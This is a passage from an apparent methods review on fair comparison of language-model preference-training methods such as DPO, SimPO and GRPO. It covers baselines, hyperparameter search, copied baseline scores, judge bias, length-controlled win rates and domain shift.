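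Training on prompts of mixed difficulty, with equal numbers of sampled answers, raised the model's score on the test problems from 67.3% to 69.6% with fine-tuning on correct answers and to 78.8% with GRPO. When the training prompts were limited to a smaller set that the starting model sometimes got right, fine-tuning scored 66.9% and GRPO 77.8%. Chaudhry then repeated the fine-tuning in three rounds, sampling new answers from the current policy for the second and third. This raised the fine-tuning score to 70.1%, so fresher samples closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO.

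The remaining 7.7 points could come from learning from wrong answers, but GRPO also collected new samples 300 times. Online DPO would help separate these explanations because it also uses wrong answers. The results also come from a single artificial task.

Two further controls tested whether the reward itself mattered. GRPO with random rewards lowered the accuracy of the model's most likely answer to 47.7%. GRPO with a reward for stating a final answer clearly, right or wrong, scored 63.7% on the same measure. When Chaudhry sampled answers at random instead, the clarity reward raised accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, a large gain from formatting alone. If a paper reports only sampled accuracy, readers could mistake such a gain for better reasoning.

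### Baselines in recent papers

Recent papers have no common list of required baselines. Nearly all of LSC-DPO's ten baselines were variants of DPO. That is reasonable for a claim about offline losses, but it does not show whether any preference loss was necessary. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) included SFT on the same chosen responses and tuned its settings separately. The best learning rate was 20 times higher for SFT than for DPO, so a shared rate would have put one of them at a disadvantage. The study also trained the SFT model for longer to check whether DPO's gains came only from additional training.

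*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) calls it unfair to compare methods that collect new data with purely offline DPO and IPO. It instead builds a version of DPO that first learns from the fixed pairs and then updates its reward estimate as new rewards arrive. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges reports that online training often works better but argues that offline methods remain worth studying. A new offline loss can therefore be useful even if it performs worse than GRPO, as long as it beats DPO and SFT on the same data. A new online method has to beat online DPO before its gains can be credited to the loss.

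## Equal starting models, data and hyperparameter search

Besides the right baseline, a controlled comparison needs the same starting model, the same data and an equally careful hyperparameter search for each method. Many researchers have borrowed these conditions from the SimPO paper, in which Meng and colleagues encouraged others to adopt their setup for fairer comparisons.

### The SimPO protocol

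Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each in a Base and an Instruct setting. In the Base setting, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat-200k, a public set of conversations, and then ran preference training on UltraFeedback's existing pairs. In the Instruct setting, they started from the developer's instruction-tuned version. They sampled five responses from it to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored the responses with the ranking model PairRM, and paired the best with the worst.

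The Base setting is more transparent because all its training data are public. The Instruct setting starts from a stronger model, but the model's developer has not disclosed how it was trained. Every method scored higher in the Instruct setting. The starting model, the source of the responses and the labeller all differ between the settings, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them.

The paper compares SimPO with eight baselines: DPO, IPO, CPO, KTO, ORPO, R-DPO, RRHF and SLiC. Meng and colleagues also released their code, data and trained models. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) starts one of its experiments from the released Llama 3 SFT model. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reuses the Base setting and most of the baselines. *SynPO* (2025), a paper on video captioning, uses all four setups for its tests on text.

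### Starting model and reference policy

The starting model can affect results more than the loss does. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 26.0% before preference training, while Llama 3 Base reached only 22.0% after training with SimPO. A new loss tested on the Instruct model could therefore beat SimPO's published Base score without improving the model.

Methods that can skip the SFT stage need particular care. ORPO can start from a pretrained model, but Meng and colleagues started it from the same SFT model as the other methods, and it performed better that way. Had they skipped SFT for ORPO alone, the effect of the missing stage would have looked like a weakness of its loss.

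The reference policy should normally be a copy of the starting model. Suppose a researcher uses the pretrained model as the reference by mistake, and SFT has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 20 more than the rejected one's. With β = 0.1, DPO starts with a margin of 2, and the pair's weight is 0.12 instead of 0.5. DPO would learn slowly from this pair while SimPO, which has no reference policy, would learn as usual, so the result would look like evidence for dropping the reference.

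### Responses and labels

Better labels can also be mistaken for a better loss. With PairRM's labels, SimPO scored 44.7% on Llama 3 Instruct, 4.4 points more than DPO. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (Li and Xu, 2026) reports that a later release of SimPO, which used labels from the stronger reward model ArmoRM, scored 53.7%. The settings may have changed too, but this gain of 9 points is about twice SimPO's original lead over DPO. A paper that trains its own method on the newer data and quotes the older DPO score would attribute much of that gain to its loss.

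How pairs are chosen affects results even when the prompts stay the same. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained models with SimPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The average gain across four benchmarks was 18.1 points with the dataset's original pairs and 16.6 with a random selection of newly collected responses.

The model that wrote the responses also matters. Li and Xu trained Mistral on pairs written by Llama 3. They acknowledge the mismatch but accept it because it affects both methods they compare. The data is therefore equal within their study, but their Mistral results are not comparable with SimPO's published ones, which used responses written by Mistral itself. The mismatch could also change how the methods rank, since one loss may work better than another on text that the policy would rarely write.

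### Template, length and updates

A chat template is the set of special markers that separates the user's turns from the model's. Training with the wrong template usually lowers the probability of every response under both the policy and the reference. Part of this error cancels in DPO's log-ratio, but SimPO has no reference, so a template error could favour DPO. A mismatch can also arise during testing. Llama 3 Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.7% to 49.8% after DPO and to 50.7% after SimPO, and Meng and colleagues list a template mismatch among the possible reasons.

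The maximum sequence length also affects the comparison, though less obviously. Meng and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens. If another researcher truncates responses at 512 tokens, two responses that were both longer than that end up the same length. Summing and averaging their log-probabilities then differ only by a constant factor, so truncation has removed the length difference that SimPO's normalisation is meant to correct. Truncation also deletes the end-of-sequence token, so the model gets less training on when to stop, and its answers may become longer.

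The number of updates depends on the batch size, the number of passes through the data and whether the examples are paired. The usual version of UltraFeedback has 61,135 training pairs, which gives 478 updates in one pass with Meng and colleagues' batch size of 128. KTO splits these pairs into 122,270 single examples. If the batch still holds 128 examples, KTO makes 955 updates, each based on half as many tokens. A fair comparison would use 256 single examples per batch, or tune the batch size separately for KTO. The optimiser should also suit the method. Meng and colleagues trained KTO with Adam, although KTO's inventors had used RMSProp.

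Low-rank training updates a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. It limits how far the policy can move and usually needs a higher learning rate than full training. If a new method trains all the weights and its baseline trains only the added ones, an improvement due to this difference can be mistaken for an effect of the new loss. Low-rank training also reduces the memory saved by dropping the reference policy, because switching off the added weights recovers the starting model, which can serve as the reference.

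### Retrained and copied baselines

Retraining every baseline takes a lot of compute, and several papers appear to have copied published scores instead. Xiao and colleagues say in the SimPER paper that they thoroughly tuned each baseline, but all 72 of their AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench scores for DPO, SLiC, IPO, KTO, CPO and SimPO exactly match the scores published by Meng and colleagues. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions on which a judge rates answers from 1 to 10. Separate training runs would almost never agree this closely.

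The same 72 scores appear again in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which is about RMiPO, a variant of SimPO with a different margin for each pair. The paper also describes extensive tuning, and lists 2, 4, 6 and 8 as the values of β tried for SimPO. However, Meng and colleagues had obtained both of SimPO's Instruct scores with a β of 2.5, which is not on that list.

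Copied tables can also contain mistakes. In the SimPER paper's table of other benchmarks, the row for DPO on Mistral Instruct contains SimPO's published scores for four tasks. It lists 35.3% on GSM8K, but DPO's published score was 40.3%. SimPER scored 40.1%, so it appears to beat DPO by almost 5 points when it was slightly behind. Copying can make evidence look more independent than it is, too. The GSM8K scores for SFT and DPO in the earlier Cal-DPO paper agree with Meng and colleagues' figures for Mistral Base, so the two papers may not be separate evidence that DPO makes models worse at mathematics.

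Copying a baseline's published score preserves its original tuning. The main risk is that the new evaluation differs from the old one, which can change scores substantially. *LSC-DPO* retested the released Llama 3 Base models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, with GPT-4.1 as the judge because OpenAI had retired the original one. The SFT model's score rose from the published 3.3% to 26.4%, while SimPO's fell from 23.4% to 20.1%. With the new judge, the SFT model would therefore beat SimPO's published score without any preference training.

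For its main comparison, *LSC-DPO* retrained the baselines in SimPO's Base setting. The table compares the resulting length-controlled win rates on Llama 3 8B with the published ones.

| Method | Published by Meng and colleagues | Retrained for *LSC-DPO* |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| R-DPO | 17.6 | 19.5 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 19.7 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 16.9 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 8.6 |
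| SLiC | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| ORPO | 12.2 | 6.4 |
| CPO | 10.8 | 11.2 |

SimPO's lead over DPO shrinks from 3.8 points to 0.5. The new method, LSC-DPO, scored 22.7%, which is 3.0 points above the retrained SimPO but only 0.7 above SimPO's published score. A different judge or chance could explain some of the differences between the columns. Tuning probably also matters, because *LSC-DPO* used one learning rate for all its UltraFeedback runs, whereas Meng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each method. IPO and ORPO each lost 5.8 points, so their low scores may be due more to the shared rate than to their loss functions.

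Retraining can weaken a baseline through poor settings, and researchers can detect this only by comparing the result with the original score. Li and Xu made this check when they retrained SimPO with its published settings. It scored 51.9%, compared with the original 53.7%, a gap within their estimated training and testing error of about 2.5 points either way. Once a retrained baseline passes this check, a researcher can tune both methods further. Papers such as *SLIME* (2026), which trains DPO and SimPO on three other base models, have no published score to check against, so readers must rely on the description of the hyperparameter search.

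### Why one β does not mean equal strength

Using the same β for every method makes the comparison unfair, because β multiplies scores of very different sizes. Suppose two 300-token responses have summed log-ratios that differ by 30. With β = 0.1, DPO's margin is 3, and the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 before training to 0.05. If the loss averages the log-ratios over tokens, the difference is only 0.1, the margin is 0.01, and the weight is still 0.498. The length-normalised loss would need β = 30 to produce the same margin as DPO.

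For a 300-token response, SimPO's usual β of 2.5 on the average log-probability is equivalent to 2.5/300, or about 0.008, on the summed log-probability. That is close to a DPO β of 0.01 and about a twelfth of DPO's common default of 0.1. The equivalent is 0.025 for 100 tokens and 0.004 for 600, so no single conversion holds for a dataset whose responses vary in length. Even when lengths are equal, SimPO's margins are not just a rescaling of DPO's, because SimPO has no reference policy.

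SimPO's two hyperparameters also interact. A pair's weight falls to one half when the difference between the two average log-probabilities reaches γ/β. The settings that Meng and colleagues chose put this point in very different places:

| Setting | β | γ | γ/β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mistral Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
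| Llama 3 Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The weight falls to one half when the chosen response's tokens are typically 2.2 times as likely as the rejected one's on Mistral Base, and 1.13 times as likely on Mistral Instruct. Changing β while holding γ fixed changes both this ratio and how quickly the weight falls.

In Liao and colleagues' formula, β appears inside the sigmoid that sets each pair's weight, so it changes which pairs dominate training. This contradicts their argument that γ is the hyperparameter that matters because β only rescales the gradient. With γ = 1, two pairs whose average log-probabilities differ by 0.5 and 1.0 have weights of 0.50 and 0.27 at β = 2, a ratio of about 2. At β = 10, their weights are 0.018 and 0.0001, a ratio of about 150.

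### Three search rules

Researchers who accept that each method needs its own settings still have to decide how long to search for them.

Using **published defaults** requires one training run per method. This rule measures how well each method works without tuning, but it favours whichever method's defaults happen to suit the new model and data. It is also unfair if the new method's "default" comes from a search on the same benchmark.

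Running an equal number of trials for every method gives each the same computing budget. This shows practitioners which method gives the best result for a fixed amount of tuning. However, the trials cover the search space less thoroughly for a method with several hyperparameters.

One way to set the search range for a hyperparameter is to extend it whenever the best value is the smallest or largest one tried. This is the best rule for comparing what two losses can achieve, because neither does worse just because its range left out a suitable setting. However, the number of training runs it takes is hard to predict.

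The table shows the number of training runs in a full grid with four learning rates. "Hyperparameters" excludes the learning rate.

| Hyperparameters in the loss | Trials with 3 values each | Trials with 5 values each | Cost of one more value, starting from 3 each | Values affordable with 48 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 36 | 100 | 12 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 108 | 500 | 36 | 2, 2 and 3 |

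One run in the *LSC-DPO* experiments took up to two hours on four H200 chips, or 8 GPU-hours. At that rate, 20 trials would take up to 160 GPU-hours and 500 trials up to 4,000, before any evaluation. Drawing settings at random makes the search more efficient, because almost every trial then tests a new value of every hyperparameter. A researcher can also extend the range of one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed, but this can miss the optimum when hyperparameters interact, as β and γ do.

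Meng and colleagues' hyperparameter search does not fully follow any of the three rules. They tried the same four learning rates for each method, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, but the number of values they tried for the hyperparameters in the loss varied by method.

| Method | Values tried in the loss | Full grid with four learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, CPO, KTO | 3 of β | 12 |
| IPO | 4 of the parameter that sets its target | 16 |
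| RRHF, ORPO | 4 of λ | 16 |
| SimPO | 2 of β, 6 of γ | 48 |
| R-DPO | 3 of β, 4 of α | 48 |
| SLiC | 4 margins, 4 of λ | 64 |

SimPO's hyperparameter grid is four times as large as DPO's. Grid size alone does not explain SimPO's success, since SLiC had the largest grid and scored lower than DPO in all four settings. KTO's search was probably too narrow. Both class weights stayed at 1, and the search covered too little of the likely learning-rate range. The rule is that KTO needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times DPO's, so if DPO's best is 5 × 10⁻⁷, KTO's would be between 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. The only value in that range that was searched was 10⁻⁶.

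The best hyperparameters found for SimPO were often at the edge of the range searched. On Mistral Base, the best γ was the largest value tried and the best learning rate was the smallest. On Mistral Instruct, the best γ was the smallest tried, and on Llama 3 Instruct, the best learning rate was the largest. Meng and colleagues report that a β of 10 works better in some settings, such as Llama 3 Instruct, but they searched only up to 2.5. The published SimPO scores may therefore be too low, and a new method that beats them might not beat a better-tuned SimPO.

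### Best results and typical results

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of tuning effort in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*. They compared DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO using all the runs in a large hyperparameter search, as well as the best ones. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on preference pairs about safety and helpfulness from the SafeRLHF dataset, and tested it on prompts from a different source, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. An OpenAssistant reward model scored the answers.

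Ahrabian and colleagues tried 5 values of β for DPO, 6 for length-normalised DPO, and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, each with several learning rates and with one or three passes through the data. They extended the ranges until the results levelled off or became extremely variable, so the design is close to the third search rule. The search took about 86,000 GPU-hours. The table gives the best result for each method, calculated from the percentage differences in the paper.

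| | DPO | Length-normalised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the SFT model | 60.7 | 62.0 | 63.7 |
| Win rate against the dataset's chosen responses | 77.1 | 77.7 | 79.5 |
| Average response length in tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |

Each method's best runs were close in quality, although the two length-normalised losses gave shorter answers and stayed nearer to the SFT model. In a direct comparison of the best runs, SimPO won 51.1% of the time and DPO 47.5%, with the rest presumably ties. Ahrabian and colleagues found a wider gap between runs at the 75th percentile, meaning runs that beat three quarters of the others with the same method. At that level, DPO won only 44.3% of the time against SimPO. Many of the DPO runs had failed to improve on the SFT model.

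This suggests that SimPO and length-normalised DPO are safer choices for someone who can run only a few trials. But a percentile depends on which values are in the search. DPO's largest β was 50 times its smallest, compared with 3.5 times for length-normalised DPO and 2.5 times for SimPO. If DPO's range had been as narrow around a good value, fewer of its runs would have failed. The results therefore reflect both how sensitive each loss is to its hyperparameters and how well the researchers could guess a suitable range in advance. Ahrabian and colleagues also warn that they tested only a small set of models, datasets and methods.

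### Sensitivity in newer methods

*LSC-DPO* (2026) measured the effect of β on Llama 3 Base. It tested DPO and three methods that change β during training: β-DPO; ε-DPO, which compares slightly higher and lower values of β for each pair; and LSC-DPO, which moves β up or down to keep the average margin near a target. The table gives length-controlled win rates for different starting values of β.

| Starting β | DPO | β-DPO | ε-DPO | LSC-DPO |
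|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 16.6 | 19.6 | 22.7 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 19.1 |
| 0.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 15.3 |
| 0.8 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 15.2 |

DPO scores 10.5 points lower with β at 0.1 than at 0.01, a much larger gap than the 3.5 points by which it trails LSC-DPO at 0.01. A paper that compared LSC-DPO at its best with DPO at the common default of 0.1 would report a 14-point lead. All four methods did best at the lowest value tried, so their optimal values may be lower still. The SimPO paper's search range for DPO also goes no lower than 0.01.

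These results also show that an adaptive method can still depend on its starting value. LSC-DPO loses 7.5 points across the range, compared with 12.6 for DPO. A correction that lowers the target margin for runs that began with too large a β recovered up to 5.1 points. The feedback itself seems to help. When *LSC-DPO* replaced it with a fixed schedule that had the same first and last values of β, the win rate was between 19.1% and 20.3%, compared with 22.7% with feedback.

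The performance of Li and Xu's method, UIDPO, drops much more abruptly when its hyperparameter α is set too high. UIDPO replaces SimPO's average log-probability with measures of how evenly information is spread across a response, and α sets the balance between these measures. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the length-controlled win rate was 62.3% at α = 0.375 but only 41.0% one step higher, at α = 0.5, which is below the starting model's 45.8%.

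Some methods with little or no tuning of their own still benefit from other people's hyperparameter searches. RMiPO computes γ separately for each pair, but keeps it between 0.3 and 1.6, the ends of SimPO's published range. On Llama 3 Instruct, different limits gave win rates from 47.5% to 50.4%, a larger spread than RMiPO's reported lead of 0.6 points over SimPER, which needs a search only for the learning rate. The RMiPO and SimPER papers both use MT-Bench scores to illustrate SimPO's sensitivity to hyperparameters, but this is weak evidence because Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench separates methods poorly.

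### Choosing settings on the test benchmark

Measured scores depend partly on chance. If a researcher picks the setting with the highest score on the test benchmark and reports that same score, it will be too high on average, and the error grows with the number of trials. Suppose that all settings of two methods are equally good, and that chance shifts each score independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of 12 trials will then be about 2.4 points too high on average, and the best of 48 about 3.3 points too high, so the method with 48 trials will appear to lead by about 0.9 points.

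This estimate suggests that the size of the search explains only part of SimPO's published lead over DPO, which was 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. It could easily explain the one-point leads that other papers report. It may also have contributed to SimPO's 3.0-point lead over DPO in Ahrabian and colleagues' best results, measured by win rate against the SFT model, because SimPO had almost five times as many settings. SimPER is at a disadvantage because its four learning rates give it only four chances of a lucky result.

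Choosing a new method's settings on the test benchmark can favour that method even when the baseline is strong. Li and Xu compared several values of α for UIDPO on AlpacaEval 2, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. UIDPO's win rate with the best value was 63.2%, against 60.8% for SimPO, which was retrained with a single published setting. With GPT-4 as the judge, UIDPO had 49.0% and SimPO 51.9%. UIDPO led only under the judge used to compare its settings, though both gaps are small enough to be chance.

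To avoid tuning on the test benchmark, researchers can choose settings on separate prompts and run the benchmark once, at the end. *LSC-DPO* did part of this by narrowing down its control settings on a subset of Anthropic's dialogues before the main evaluation. The baselines need to be tuned in the same way, with the same validation prompts and judge. If a paper also reports how the best validation score rises with the number of trials, readers can compare the methods at the number of trials they can run themselves.

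## Evaluation, random seeds and statistical tests

A flawed evaluation can rank methods in the wrong order even when they are well tuned. The measure may give higher scores for something other than quality, such as length. The gap between two methods may also be smaller than the variation between training runs of the same method.

### Win rate and judge error

Studies of chat models usually rank methods by win rate against a fixed opponent. Zhang and Ranganath give a theoretical reason for this choice. They set two conditions for a measure based on preference data. First, if there is one prompt and each side has only one possible response, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response. Second, the measure must weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that only the average preference probability, or the average of some increasing function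 of it, meets both conditions. Accuracy at ranking the pairs in a dataset fails the second condition because the model may almost never write those responses.

The proof concerns people's true preferences, but most studies use a language model as the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the bias that a judge's errors cause. Let θ be the true win rate. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge picks the new model's response when people prefer it, and q₀ the probability that it picks the opponent's response when people prefer that one. The expected measured win rate is

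θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time in both cases and the true win rate is 60%. The new model then wins 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of comparisons through correct verdicts and 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% through mistaken ones, for a measured win rate of 54%. Its lead over 50% is multiplied by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1 = 0.4, falling from 10 points to 4.

Spangher and colleagues used a judge that was about this accurate. Their 200 prompts give a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a measured win rate of 54% would be only 1.1 standard errors above 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, a researcher would need about 200 prompts with a perfect judge and about 1,200 with this one.

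Evaluating on more prompts does not remove the bias when a judge's errors favour one side. If the judge favours longer answers and the new model writes them, it might pick the new model on 90% of the prompts where that model is better (q₁ = 0.9), but pick the opponent on only 70% of the prompts where the opponent is better (q₀ = 0.7). A new model that is better on exactly half the prompts would then have a measured win rate of 60%.

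Solving the formula for θ gives a correction, where p is the measured win rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the first example, the correction turns 54% back into 60%, but dividing by 0.4 also raises the standard error from 3.5 points to 8.8. The researcher also has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from human labels. With 100 labels for each, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a total standard error of about 12 points. If people instead judged 200 pairs directly, the standard error would be 3.5 points and the judge would be unnecessary. The correction is therefore most useful when the judge is accurate, or when the same human labels can serve many comparisons.

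Reusing the labels is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this for judges that mark single answers right or wrong. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 65%, but the judge assesses A's answers with 65% accuracy and B's with 75%. The measured scores are then 56.0% for A and 57.5% for B, which puts B ahead. Correcting both scores with a shared accuracy of 70% gives 65.0% and 68.8%, which widens B's false lead from 1.5 to 3.8 points.

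Fiedler found such differences in real data. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. In one comparison, a shared correction gave a confident result with the wrong sign. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts showed a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, with a confidence interval, before trusting any corrected comparison.

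### Length-controlled win rate

Length is the best-known source of one-sided judge errors. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for it with a regression. They model the judge's probability of preferring the new model as

σ(a + φ · tanh(d) + b · g)

Here a is the overall difference in quality between the two models, and d is the difference in length between their answers, in standard deviations. The number φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference, g is the difficulty of the prompt, and b measures how much difficulty affects the comparison. The function tanh flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the regression, the method sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all 805 prompts.

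Suppose two models are equally good, so that a and b are zero, and φ is 0.6. On a prompt where the new model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the regression predicts that it wins 61% of the time, compared with 50% without the length term.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. For a GPT-4 Turbo model compared with its own ordinary answers, the raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and the length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. That correlation covers 38 models of very different quality, so it doesn't show that the measure can distinguish two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model.

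Length still affects win rates after the correction. Claude 2.1's length-controlled win rate rose from 18.2% with the concise instruction to 30.3% with the detailed one, a bigger change than most published differences between preference losses. Part of that rise may reflect better answers, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 8B model trained to obey length limits also varied, between 23% and 29%, depending on the length requested.

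The regression can also remove real quality, because if a model's answers are longer because they contain more information, it attributes some of that benefit to length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a DPO model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than a rival model's and had a low AlpacaEval 2 score, which the paper attributes to the length correction. Reward models have a related problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two methods that weakened the link between reward and length but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. Readers are less likely to misread a length-controlled win rate if the paper also reports the raw win rate and the average response length.

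### Proxy reward and quality against KL divergence

A reward model's score is easier to obtain than a judge's verdict, but it is unreliable if the policy was trained against that reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) distinguishes the "gold" reward, which represents people's true preferences, from the proxy that a developer fits to a limited number of comparisons. As training raises the proxy reward, the gold reward at first grows roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Beyond some point, the gold reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. The method with the higher proxy reward may therefore produce the worse model.

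Average reward and win rate can rank two models differently even when the reward is accurate. Suppose a new model's reward is 0.5 higher than its opponent's on nine prompts out of ten and 6 lower on the tenth. Its average reward is 0.15 lower, but its expected win rate under the Bradley–Terry model is 56%.

Plotting quality against KL divergence shows whether a method is better or has only moved further. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, made such plots for DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the results with the dataset's summaries. For all three losses, the win rate generally rose with KL divergence and then fell. The curve

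R = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence,

fitted the results well. With positive a and b, it peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Runs with a small β often did best after only a quarter of the data, so a comparison at the end of training may catch one method near its peak and another well past it.

At the same β, IPO stayed closer to the reference policy and deteriorated less. The same β can constrain different losses to different degrees, so comparing whole curves is fairer than comparing results at a single β. The largest model also deteriorated less than the smallest, so the shape of the curve depends on the model as well as the loss.

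The same experiments show that training statistics are poor substitutes for win rate. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy at ranking preference pairs had almost no correlation with win rate. An apparent weak correlation for IPO disappeared among models of the same size. The loss predicted win rate no better. Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rate against the fall in the log-probability of chosen responses. Win rate rose at first as these responses became less likely, and then declined, so a moderate fall in log-probability is not a sign of failed training.

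*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses curves of this kind to compare ε-DPO with DPO and with TR-DPO, which updates the reference policy during training. In tests on Anthropic's dialogues, ε-DPO reached a higher peak than DPO and achieved higher quality than TR-DPO at the same KL divergence. Each curve had only four values of β, so the true peaks could lie between them. Gorbatovski and colleagues rank methods by win rate and use quality–KL curves as an additional diagnostic. That is reasonable, because users benefit from better responses and are not directly affected by how far the model is from the reference policy. KL divergence also adds up over tokens, so a method that produces longer responses may have a higher KL divergence than another even if it changes each token's probabilities no more.

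### Preference tuning under domain shift

A ranking of methods may also apply only to prompts like the ones in the training data. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on one domain and evaluating them on another. The domain changed from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from refusing help with cybercrime to refusing help with violence. For the first two tasks, GPT-5-nano compared each model's output with a reference response from the dataset.

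The table gives Llama's win rates for summaries when both SFT and preference training used only Reddit data.

| Method | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods such as DPO specialise too much in the training domain, while GRPO transfers better. The news column only weakly supports this. DPO, GRPO and PPO are within 1.6 points of each other there, and DPO is far better on Reddit. A large gap between Reddit and news win rates can mean poor transfer, but it can also mean that a method did very well on Reddit. PPO's gap is negative because its Reddit win rate fell below SFT's. The two columns also use different reference summaries, and the untrained model already had a gap of 29 points,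 almost as large as DPO's.

Training on news improved the news summaries most. DPO's win rate on news was 78.5% with synthetic news pairs, whose chosen summaries came from a larger model, but 62.9% when the same larger model summarised Reddit posts instead. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on the same domain, not from the quality of the writing.

Win rate did not reveal a side effect of this training, because the judge compares one pair at a time and each summary looked fine on its own. About 10% of the resulting summaries followed the larger model's template, starting with "The article discusses" and continuing with phrases such as "The author argues". The template appeared in about 0.2% of the human references and about 0.2% of the summaries from models trained on Reddit. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.46 after ordinary SFT to between 0.07 and 0.08 for the offline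 methods.

The judge's instructions also affected the results. With a general instruction, DPO trained on engineering questions won 61.5% of comparisons on cooking questions, and DPO trained on the larger model's cooking answers won 75.5%. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the domain, the win rates became 57.6% and 79.0%, widening the gap from 14 points to 21. They also compared the general judge with people on 60 questions per domain. The judge agreed with people 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, but with only 60 questions, each of these figures has an error of about 6 points.

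### The OXRL study

Exact-match accuracy needs no judge, because a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. Li used it in OXRL, a March 2026 study of about 240 training runs and one of the few large comparisons to repeat runs with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, such as the order of the training data.

Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K's training problems and tested them on 1,319 other problems. The preference pairs came from each model's own answers, and the 7-billion-parameter models used low-rank training. The table gives accuracy for the main methods. SGRPO is a version of GRPO.

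| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

Li concludes that the ranking of methods depends on model size, since SimPO is worst at 1.5 billion parameters and best at 7 billion. Li also concludes that changing DPO's loss brings no reliable gain, and that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods span 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. On three general benchmarks, training with any of the methods changed the average score by at most 0.3 points.

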